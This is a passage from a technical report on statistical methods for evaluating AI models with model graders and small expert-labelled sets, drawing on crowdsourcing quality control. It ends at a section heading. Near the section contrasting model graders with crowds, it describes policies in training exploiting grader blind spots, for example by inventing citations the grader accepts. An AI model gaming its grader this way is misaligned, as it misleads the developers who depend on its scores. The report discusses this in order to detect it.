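As the policy improves, the grader agrees with the experts more often but saves fewer expert labels. Agreement can be high even when the grader is useless. If a policy is right 95% of the time and the grader rejects a random 5% of its answers, the grader and the experts agree on 90.5% of answers and the raw pass rate is correct on average, but the grader's verdicts don't reduce the number of expert labels needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate of at least 50% and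 below 100%.

Comparing agreement with the policy's score makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. This is true if the grader answers a multiple-choice question itself and marks the policy right when the two answers match. It may be false if the grader has a reference answer, or if developers have enough data to train a specialized grader. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit of 2/ε on the multiplier for PPI++, where ε is the grader's error rate divided by the policy's and is at most 1. If the policy is wrong 10% of the time and the grader misjudges 2% of its answers, each label could therefore be worth up to ten.

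They tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as graders. The multiplier stayed below two, and often far below it, for every model they scored except Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the graders. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, the multiplier with GPT-4 as grader came close to two for some models but never reached it.

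Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer helped consistently. The multiplier still stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the grader, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the grader. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the multipliers are out of date, but the theorem applies to current models too because it depends only on how the grader's mistakes compare with the policy's.

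### How an accurate grader can reverse a ranking

An evaluator who only wants to know which policy is best may still need the correction, because Dorner and colleagues show that an accurate grader can rank policies in exactly the wrong order. The order stays the same if the grader shrinks every difference by the same factor.

Suppose a grader answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 84 right, and marks a policy's answer correct whenever it matches the grader's. Two policies get those 84 right and also some that the grader gets wrong. The first gets 90 right in total, so it disagrees with the grader on six and has a raw score of 94%. The second gets 96 right, disagrees on twelve, and scores 88%. Each correct answer beyond those 84 lowers a policy's raw score by one point, because the grader has that question wrong.

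Real policies follow this pattern closely enough for it to matter, though not exactly. Dorner and colleagues graded the ten best models on a July 2024 MMLU leaderboard using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key. The ranking changed substantially, even though Llama's answers were correct on 79% of the questions.

A grader's agreement rate alone guarantees very little about whether it ranks policies correctly. A grader that agrees with the truth on 90% of a policy's answers may score that policy up to ten points too high or too low. The errors for two policies can go in opposite directions, so the grader is certain to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. To guarantee the correct ranking when the true gap is two points, the grader would need to agree with the truth on more than 99% of each policy's answers.

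### One trusted set for many policies

The limit of two applies when the evaluator must measure the grader's errors separately for each policy. Lee and colleagues avoid these separate measurements by assuming that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Under this assumption, the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every policy, so the evaluator can measure them once and correct the scores of any number of later policies without more labels.

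Suppose the evaluator in the running example reuses the 200 labels from the old policy, which was 60% accurate, to score a new policy that is 80% accurate. The grader accepts 78% of the new answers. PPI subtracts the old six-point error and gives 72%, which is eight points too low. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 80%, which is correct.

Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They held the accuracy of the new answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the answers in the trusted set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, while PPI and two other methods were biased whenever the two accuracies differed. But they gave the simulated grader fixed error rates. In their test on real votes from Chatbot Arena, Rogan–Gladen reduced the bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they split the labeled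 votes at random, so the trusted set resembled the votes being scored. Neither test shows whether labels on one policy's answers can correct another policy's score.

They acknowledge that a grader may also respond to length or style. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, correcting each group and combining the results. This works only for features the evaluator has thought to measure. In the yes-or-no example above, the grader accepts 84 of the first policy's 90 correct answers and 84 of the second's 96, so its sensitivity falls from 93% to 88% just because the second policy gives more correct answers.

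### When the correction gets the sign wrong

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared labels on real answers by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. He could check each correction against the answer key, which covers every question. He used a random third of the questions as the trusted set and the rest as the test set.

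For the shared version of Rogan–Gladen, he measured the error rates on Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with one whose answers experts have already labeled. PPI++ used labels from both models on half as many questions, so the total number of labels was the same. The table gives the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the grader.

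| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

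Gemma was the better model, but its raw score was well below Qwen's. The grader accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it accepted most of the wrong answers from both. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

The shared correction then made the error more than twice as large. When both models use the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the comparison and

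corrected difference = raw difference / J

A shared correction cannot fix a raw comparison that points the wrong way, because dividing by a positive J keeps the sign and enlarges the gap. Here, dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ has to use another model's labels and remain unbiased, the weight on the grader's verdicts must be 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

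He also derives how far the borrowed error rates move a single score:

error = [ *t* × difference in sensitivity − (1 − *t*) × difference in specificity ] / J

Here *t* is the new policy's true accuracy, the differences are the new policy's rates minus the old policy's, and J comes from the old policy. For Gemma in biology, the formula gives about −46 points, which accounts for most of the actual error of −52 points. Much smaller differences matter too. If the running example's grader had a sensitivity of 0.85 instead of 0.90 on a new policy that is 80% accurate, the shared correction would estimate that policy's accuracy at 73%.

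Using separate labels removed the confident wrong answer but made Rogan–Gladen's interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap threefold, and its interval just missed the true value. Doubling its labels narrowed the interval but did not bring the estimate much closer. Both PPI++ estimates used the same random third of the questions, so an unlucky split probably explains much of the overstatement.

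The experiment may exaggerate how much graders' error rates differ between policies. The graders judged the reasoning, but the gold label covered only the final choice, so marking down a correct choice for thin reasoning counted as a grader error. Even so, explanations do differ between models, and training a policy against a grader could increase those differences.

In biology, the evaluator could have seen that sharing labels was unsafe, because the difference in J between the two models was −0.29, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to −0.13. In mathematics, the same check would not have revealed the problem. The stronger grader, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 on one model and 0.67 on the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but with the shared correction Gemma 3 appeared 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded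 zero. With PPI++ and separate labels, it appeared 0.8 points behind, with an interval from −8.3 to +6.0.

A correct comparison between two models doesn't show that the grader is sound, either. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but the true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The difference between the pass rates was almost exactly right because Mistral Large overstated both accuracies by 39 points.

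Fiedler recommends that a published evaluation state its estimator, the size of its trusted set and whether the models share labels. It should report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and a comparison should also report the difference in J. Authors should explain which sources of chance their intervals include, and calculate those intervals by resampling the same questions for both models. If J is low or differs between models, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the estimator that gives the preferred result.

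Following this advice reduces the savings from shared labels, because checking whether J differs between models requires expert labels on every model, at least at first. Sharing saves labels overall only if the error rates prove stable and the evaluator goes on to score many similar models. Without evidence of that stability, PPI++ with separate labels for each model is safer, and the limits on savings apply again.

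### Very small trusted sets

PPI++ is less reliable when labels are scarce, because it uses the same few labels to estimate how much weight to give the grader's verdicts. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, studied this with more than 50,000 chatbot replies that people had marked as refusals or not. They repeatedly drew a small labeled sample and 1,000 unlabeled replies, then estimated how often the chatbots refused. Over the whole collection, PPI++ had less error than the labels alone. For individual chatbots, its error ranged from about 30% lower than that of the labels alone to as much as 20% higher.

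They suspect that PPI++ does worst when the grader gives nearly the same verdict every time. Suppose an evaluator has 20 labeled answers, and the grader accepted 19 of them, 17 correctly. The weight PPI++ gives the grader is roughly the gap between how often accepted and rejected answers are correct. Here it is 0.89 if the one rejected answer is wrong and −0.11 if it is correct, so that single answer determines whether PPI++ relies on the grader heavily or hardly at all.

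Eyre and Madras reduce the problem with ridge regression, which adds a constant to the denominator of the weight and so shrinks the weight toward zero. They also tried replacing the straight-line adjustment with an S-shaped curve. In cases where PPI++ had more error than the labels alone, both methods had about 10% less error than the labels alone. Their improvement over the labels alone was greatest at around 20 labels, and with more labels the ridge version became almost the same as PPI++.

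*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives exactly when PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the expert labels alone. It is the source of the threshold given earlier for normally distributed data, a correlation above 1/√(*n* − 2). It also shows that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate biases the estimate and tends to make the intervals too narrow.

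The remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to choose the weight for the other, and average the two estimates. This raises the required correlation to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2), which is an increase from 0.24 to 0.35 with 20 labels and from 0.07 to 0.10 with 200. In their example with yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with split labels was the best method over the whole range of plausible grader quality at 50 labels, but no single method was best over that range at 20.

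An evaluator cannot reliably choose a method by trying each one and keeping whichever looks best, because that choice would depend on the same few labels. Mani and colleagues recommend choosing in advance, based on what is already known about the grader.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, turned such findings into working rules. His software package, evalstats, gives no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 expert labels, and he advises collecting at least 30 for each condition being compared. The minimum of 15 is a practical cutoff, set where his simulations had the most trouble controlling false positives without losing the power to detect real effects. He also cites Eyre and Madras's results. The package shrinks the weight when the labels leave it uncertain.

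Arawjo also simulated how much a grader adds to a small trusted set. At a squared correlation of 0.4, close to the running example's 0.385, adding the grader was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many labels. At 0.6, it was equivalent to having about 2.3 times as many. Below 0.2, he doesn't consider the grader worth using, since the gain could be as little as 6%. Even a useful grader adds little to a very small set. With 30 labels, 300 graded items and a squared correlation of 0.4, the gain is equivalent to about 17 more labels.

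Running significance tests on the raw scores instead is much worse, and high agreement with people doesn't make it safe. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, the false positive rate peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect, and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. A likely reason is that tests easily detect a precise grader's small, consistent preference for one condition, which random errors would have hidden.

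He gives an example with 860 essays on four topics, written by US students learning English. Six language models scored the essays, and the average of their scores agreed substantially with trained raters' scores on a sample of 30 essays per topic. A test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After correction with the raters' scores for the 120 sampled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

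A corrected estimate may still mislead if the significance test relies on large samples. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that the standard PPI significance test could give too many false positives when labels were few and the simulated data had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The paper proposes a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences between two systems to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. This test controlled false positives better but was less likely to detect real differences, and it assumes the differences are symmetric around their average.

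### Choosing a grader by the labels it saves

Evaluators can choose between graders by how much each one reduces the number of expert labels needed. Gao and colleagues do this for machine translation, which has dozens of automatic metrics. To calculate their measure, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, they take two translation systems and find the difference between the systems' human ratings on each text, then the difference between their metric scores. They square the correlation between these two sets of differences and average the result over all pairs of systems.

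At a ratio of 0.4, PPI++ needs about 40% fewer human ratings. Dorner and colleagues' limit of a factor of two corresponds to a ratio of 0.5.

Gao and colleagues calculated the ratio for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six datasets from the annual WMT translation competitions of 2022 to 2024. The resulting rankings of metrics differed substantially from those based on the usual measures of agreement, which average each system's scores and then check whether people and the metric put the systems in a similar order. A metric can do well on that test and still give little information about which system translated a particular text better, and that information is what reduces the number of labels needed.

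The saving ratio also separated the metrics more clearly, because it uses every text instead of one average per system. On the Japanese-to-English data, it showed a significant difference between the two metrics in 500 of the 595 pairs, compared with 389 for the best of the older measures. Its rankings also changed less when the researchers used only some of the texts.

The savings also depend on having people rate both systems' translations of the same texts. On three of the six datasets, using different texts for each system more than doubled the variance of the corrected comparison.

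A metric with a high saving ratio may still be unfit for use on its own. The ratio depends on the squared correlation, which has no sign, so a metric that consistently gave worse translations higher scores could still have a high ratio, and PPI++ could use it by giving it a negative weight. A metric that correlates positively with human ratings can also be badly biased. When used alone, GEMBA, a grader based on a language model, gave very narrow 95% intervals for the differences between systems, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. When PPI++ combined GEMBA's scores with human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

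## What crowdsourcing learned from questions with known answers

Companies that pay people to label data had to deal with unreliable graders long before anyone used models as graders. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for a few cents each, the person or company paying, called the requester, may hire hundreds of people to judge search results or classify sentences. Some workers are careful, some misread the instructions, and some click at random to get paid. If experts had to check every answer, there would be little reason to hire the workers, so requesters check a sample.

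### How gold questions work

A gold question is one whose correct answer the requester already knows. The requester mixes gold questions into the ordinary work, where workers shouldn't be able to recognize them, and uses each worker's accuracy on them to estimate that worker's accuracy on the rest.

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how CrowdFlower, a company that ran crowdsourcing jobs, used gold items, which are questions with known answers. Workers had to pass a training round of 20 gold items before they could earn anything, then saw five more for every 20 ordinary items. A worker who got one wrong was shown the right answer with an explanation. CrowdFlower first warned and then banned workers whose accuracy on the gold items fell too low.

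Ipeirotis (2011) argued in a workshop talk that a pass mark gives workers the wrong incentives. Good workers have no reason to do better than the pass mark, and requesters fire decent workers whose labels are still useful. He proposed paying each worker according to how many people with the same error rates it would take to reach the required quality. A model grader isn't paid, but the point about useful labels still applies, since PPI++ can make some use of labels from a mediocre grader that a pass mark would exclude.

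### Weighting workers by their error rates

When several workers answer the same item, the requester can also give more weight to the better workers. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tried this in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, using language tasks that experts had already labeled, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They collected ten answers per item on five tasks, a total of 21,690 answers, for $25.82. On the sentence pairs, a majority vote of ten workers was right 89.7% of the time, while earlier studies had found that experts agreed on 91% to 96% of such pairs.

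To weight the votes, they compared each worker's answers with the expert labels and estimated how likely that worker was to give each answer when the truth was yes and when it was no. The ratio of those two probabilities is the weight of the vote. If workers have the error rates of the running example's grader, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.90/0.30, or 3, and a rejection divides them by 0.70/0.10, or 7. When two such workers accept an answer and a third rejects it, the answer passes a majority vote. But if the odds were even before the votes, they are 9 to 7 afterward, so the chance that the answer is correct is only 56%.

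Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 points on the sentence pairs and 3.4 points on a task about the order of events. Snow and colleagues proposed the method for use with a small amount of expert-labeled data, but they tested it with more. They estimated workers' error rates from the expert labels on 95% of the items, scored the remaining 5%, and rotated until they had scored every item. The gains therefore show what weighting can add when expert labels are plentiful, although the error rate estimates were still rough for the many workers who had answered only 20 items.

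The crowd also caught an expert's mistake. On 177 sentences containing the word "president", the workers' majority differed from the gold label once, by nine votes to one, over a sentence about the Egyptian president that the gold label had marked as being about the head of a company. (A later section deals with errors and disagreement among experts.)

### Which questions to use as gold

Workers learn from gold questions, including things the requester didn't mean to teach. Le and colleagues had 255 workers sort shopping-search results into four categories. Of the results being tested, 82.67% were "Not Matching", so a worker who always chose that category would have been right that often. The researchers split the workers into five groups and gave each group gold questions with a different share of "Not Matching" answers, from 8% to 84%.

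Individual accuracy rose steadily from 69% to 79% as the share of gold questions whose answer was "Not Matching" increased. But the majority vote was most accurate, at 87.67%, in the group where that share was 47%, compared with 85% in the group whose gold questions nearly matched the real mix. Workers in the matched group had probably learned which answer was usually right and chose it when unsure. That helps each worker's score, but it also leads them all to make the same mistakes on unusual items, which voting can't fix.

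The evidence for a balanced mix is limited. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 600 results, so the gap between the two groups would be 16 results. Only 25 workers in one group and 17 in the other had passed the training. Appen, which later bought CrowdFlower's business, still advises customers to use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" gold questions.

For a model grader, this advice applies to the worked examples in its prompt, which can bias its verdicts in the same way. It doesn't apply to a trusted set used only for measurement, because measurement doesn't change a grader whose prompt and weights stay fixed. The right mix for that set depends on the correction method.

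Gold questions also have to be hard enough. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) spent almost £800 on crowd workers to find errors in summaries, and included one error that was meant to be obvious. Only 24% of the workers passed this check. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed, but models still had trouble with subtler errors. A question that catches inattentive people may therefore be useless for testing automated graders, whose mistakes have other causes.

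Writing good gold questions by hand is expensive. Oleson and colleagues (2011) developed a cheaper method called programmatic gold, in which the requester observes the mistakes workers make and introduces them into items with known answers. For example, if workers often overlook a wrong model number in a product listing, the requester can change the number in correct listings and know that the right answer is now "no". Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, note that this makes it cheaper to produce many gold questions from a small handwritten set.

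Gold sets also need upkeep. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that adds new items based on answers from accurate workers and removes items that are old or too subjective.

### How many control questions are enough

Every gold question takes up time that a worker could have spent on an item whose answer nobody knows. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for jobs where workers estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest model, each worker has a constant bias plus random error. If each worker answers *ℓ* questions and *k* of them are gold (they call these control questions), the expected squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

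(1 + 1/*k*) / (*ℓ* − *k*)

Adding control questions lowers the numerator, because the requester learns more about each worker's bias, but it also lowers the denominator, because workers answer fewer real items. The best *k* is roughly the square root of *ℓ*. For workers who answer 100 questions each, the exact optimum is nine, and using either one control question or 50 would make the error about two-thirds larger. If workers differ in how noisy they are as well as in their bias, the optimum rises to about 15.

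A more elaborate method also scores workers by how well they agree with one another on the real items. It needs far fewer control questions, about *ℓ* divided by the square root of the number of real items. With 10,000 items and as many workers, one control question per worker would be enough. But this depends on having the right statistical model. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased workers and analyzed their answers with a model that assumed no bias, the method needed almost half of all questions to be controls, and it still did worse than scoring workers on the control questions alone.

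The researchers also used two real datasets. In one, 386 people predicted the results of American football games and showed no common bias. In the other, 155 students guessed the prices of household goods, and every one of them tended to guess too low. Averaging more students' guesses would not have brought the estimates closer to the real prices. The guesses alone could not reveal the shared bias, so the researchers needed items with known prices to correct it.

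The square-root rule doesn't apply to model graders, because the experts' time is scarcer than the grader's. The rule also assumes that several workers answer each item and that their random errors average out. The earlier power calculations are a better guide for a single grader.

### Estimating error rates without any gold labels

Requesters can sometimes do without gold questions entirely. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the truth. It works in a loop:

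1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional truth to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Use those rates to weight the votes, as Snow and colleagues did, and calculate a new probability for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This may look circular, but there is real information in how often raters agree. Suppose two raters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If a share *t* of items is truly correct, then

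covariance of the two raters' verdicts = *t* × (1 − *t*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the raters' values of Youden's J. Under this assumption, raters can agree more often than chance only because they are both tracking the truth. With three or more raters who are better than chance, the pattern of agreement is enough to work out everyone's error rates and *t* as well.

If raters share mistakes, the method also counts their agreement on those mistakes as accuracy. Suppose the raters are three copies of the running example's grader, which always give the same verdict. The provisional truth then consists of the grader's verdicts, every copy matches it perfectly, and the loop stops at once. The method's estimates are that all three graders are perfect and the policy is 66% accurate, when the policy is actually 60% accurate and each grader has a J of 0.60.

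Medical statisticians have studied less extreme cases. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independent errors gave biased estimates, with intervals that often missed the true values. These estimates were still much better than those obtained by treating one imperfect test as if it were always right. The data may also not reveal how the errors are related. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, notes that two common models of shared error are very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, even though they give substantially different accuracy estimates. It discusses solving this by establishing the true infection status of some of the patients, who then serve as a small trusted set.

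Model graders share a lot of mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority vote of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation *φ* between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this to a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

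For *k* = 9 models, this gives 2.2. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. On one set of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate on that set, and the Dawid–Skene method was 70.7% accurate. On another set, Dawid–Skene was slightly more accurate than the majority vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

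Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same data. The comparison probably makes the people look better than they were, because the correct answers were defined as the majority opinion of the same annotators whose votes made up the panels. The difference may also be shrinking. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. If many workers consult the same chatbot, their mistakes will no longer be independent.

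### When workers recognize the gold questions

Gold questions measure a worker's ordinary performance only if the worker can't spot them. A gold set is small, so different workers keep seeing the same questions. Checco and colleagues showed that workers who pool what they see can use this repetition to work out which questions are probably gold.

They simulated the effect using records from two real jobs in which workers had classified political texts. They assumed that all workers shared information and answered carefully only when a question was probably gold. Measured accuracy stayed above the 70% pass mark, while time spent fell by about half in one job and by up to four-fifths in some versions of the other. The requester would have seen acceptable scores even though most of the work was random clicking. If only a tenth of the workers had shared information, they would have saved almost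 no time.

Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 people, Checco and colleagues flagged the gold questions openly for one group. These workers spent longer on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, and their overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% without flags. When the flags were unreliable, workers performed about the same as those who saw no flags. But the workers knew the requester had supplied the flags, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are trying to avoid work.

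The proposed defenses all have drawbacks. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would make them harder to recognize but raise the job's cost by about 54%. Showing the least-used gold questions first made almost no difference. Keeping the same workers for longer helps because fewer people see each gold question. Generating new gold questions every time would be close to ideal if they were different enough from one another, but designing them takes work. Requesters can also look for workers who agree with others only on gold questions or who rush through the other questions, but workers can adapt to both checks, and timing checks may penalize honest workers who are fast.

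A model grader that judges each answer separately cannot share information between calls. The trusted set can still leak into the grader through its training data or through the people who tune its prompt, as a later section discusses.

### Where model graders differ from crowds

Unlike crowd workers, model graders don't get tired or bored. A developer can rerun them on the whole trusted set after every change to the prompt, which a requester couldn't ask of a worker. They may also be more accurate. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed more closely with human coders than 165 American crowd workers did.

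But rerunning a grader adds little new evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained the same small model twice as a grader, changing only the random seed. Adding the second version to a panel contributed about a tenth of an independent vote. Using stronger models from different companies doesn't solve this. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of a set of preference judgments, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they counted as about 1.4 independent votes. Adding small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent votes to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. Yet the three frontier models alone had the more accurate majority vote, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find shared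 mistakes and choose the voting method.

Removing bad workers also helps less when the graders are models. In a crowd of 200, one person with an unusual blind spot affects a few items, and the others usually outvote them. When a developer uses one grader for everything, that grader's blind spots affect every score and reward.

The largest difference is that the items crowd workers judged didn't change in response to the workers' mistakes. The search results in Le and colleagues' experiment were the same whether workers judged them well or badly. When a grader is used to train a policy, the policy's outputs change in response to the grader's mistakes, so grader errors that were rare in the trusted set can become common.

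Programmatic gold is the crowdsourcing practice best suited to this. A developer could have experts read some of the answers that earn high rewards during training, identify the faults the grader missed, and add the same faults to answers known to be correct. If a policy has learned to invent citations, for example, the developer can add invented citations to correct answers and count how many the grader accepts. The developer can't use the results to correct the policy's average score, because the altered answers aren't a random sample of its outputs. The test also covers only faults that an expert has already noticed.

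## Measuring how well a grader agrees with experts

Requesters usually score crowd workers by the share of gold questions they get right. But studies of model graders report half a dozen metrics for the same kind of comparison, and a grader can look excellent on one and useless on another.

### What the common measures count

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict. In the 200-answer table from the start of the report, they agree on 164 answers (108 acceptances and 56 rejections), or 82%.

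Some of that agreement would occur even if the grader ignored the answers. The experts accept 60% of them and the grader 66%, so by chance both would accept 0.60 × 0.66 of the answers and both would reject 0.40 × 0.34, which adds up to 53.2%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532) = 0.62

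Kappa is often much lower than raw agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), two physicians independently judged whether a chatbot's answers met 911 criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, but kappa was only 0.51 because chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of items on which the grader and the experts both gave it, divided by the number of times the grader gave it plus the number of times the experts did. For acceptances this is 216 / (132 + 120), or 0.86, and for rejections it is 112 / (68 + 80), or 0.76, so macro-F1 is 0.81. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.80.

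Signed error is the grader's average minus the experts' average, here +6 points. Unlike the other measures, it shows which way the grader errs.

Now suppose the same grader, with the same error rates, scores answers from a stronger policy that gets 190 right and 10 wrong. The grader accepts 171 of the correct answers and 3 of the wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a grader that accepts every answer.

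| Measure | Example grader, 60% correct | Example grader, 95% correct | Accepts everything, 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Signed error (points) | +6 | −8 | +5 |

The grader that accepts everything has the highest raw agreement of the three. Kappa and macro-F1 show that it is a poor grader, but they also drop sharply for the example grader on the stronger policy, even though its error rates haven't changed. Only balanced accuracy stays the same, but ten wrong answers are too few to measure it well. A grader that rejects seven of the ten could have a true specificity anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

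For graders that give scores instead of verdicts, many studies report a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 if the grader and the experts put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Rank correlation doesn't detect a constant difference in scores, so a grader that gives every essay exactly one point more than the experts has a perfect rank correlation and a signed error of +1. Ties are another problem, because on a five-point scale at least 20 of every 100 items must share a score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond correlation* that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle so many ties.

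### Choosing between graders

Collot and colleagues argue for choosing graders by balanced accuracy, or equivalently J, mainly because a grader with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between policies. J also doesn't depend on how many wrong answers are in the trusted set, or on which verdict the researcher calls "positive".

In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 outputs violate a safety policy. Grader A catches 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while grader B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, with a J of 0.61 compared with 0.49 for B.

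They also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. In 75% of these, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five policies, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated graders had error rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many were worse than guessing. A developer choosing among three competent graders might see smaller differences between the metrics.

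J also leaves out random error in the measured rates. Grader A's verdicts vary more than B's because it raises more alarms, and this almost exactly cancels its advantage. Both graders have a squared correlation with the truth of 0.18, so either would save about 18% of the expert labels with PPI++. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, 200 of 1,000 outputs are violations. Grader A catches 50 with 20 false alarms, and grader B catches 40 with none. A has a slightly higher J (0.225 against 0.20), but B has a higher squared correlation (0.17 against 0.12) and would save more labels.

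J suits a developer who will compare raw pass rates over many thousands of outputs, because random error is then small and the main danger is that the grader's error rates differ slightly between policies. The squared correlation is more useful to a developer who plans to correct the scores with expert labels. Collot and colleagues also recommend inspecting the two error rates separately.

### Comparing the grader with people

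A kappa of 0.62 is hard to interpret without knowing what kappa a human grader would get. The usual test is therefore whether the grader agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another, though this comparison is easy to set up unfairly.

Suppose three experts and a grader each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two experts agree on 82% of items. The majority vote of the three experts is right 97% of the time, and the grader matches it on 88% of items. A researcher comparing 82% with 88% would wrongly conclude that the grader is more accurate than the experts. Comparing each expert with the majority instead favors the experts, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. The experts would then score 91%, and the grader would appear slightly worse than they are.

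The leave-one-out comparison avoids both mistakes. The researcher sets one expert aside, compares that expert and the grader with the same remaining experts, and repeats this for each expert. In the example, the grader and each expert score 82%.

Even a fair comparison can make a grader look better than it is if the experts often disagree. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a random answer will match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items where people agreed and items where they disagreed. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet with people on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with any number of raters. Over all the items, Sonnet's agreement with the human majority (0.72) was slightly higher than people's agreement with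 one another (0.70). On the 58% of items where all five people chose the same label, Sonnet scored 0.83 and people scored 1.00.

That last comparison is a bit unfair to Sonnet, because the researchers had selected those items for perfect human agreement. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with some of the labels too. Sonnet disagreed with 11% of the unanimous labels, and those disagreements are much more likely to be grader errors than its disagreements on items that divided the annotators.

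### The alternative annotator test

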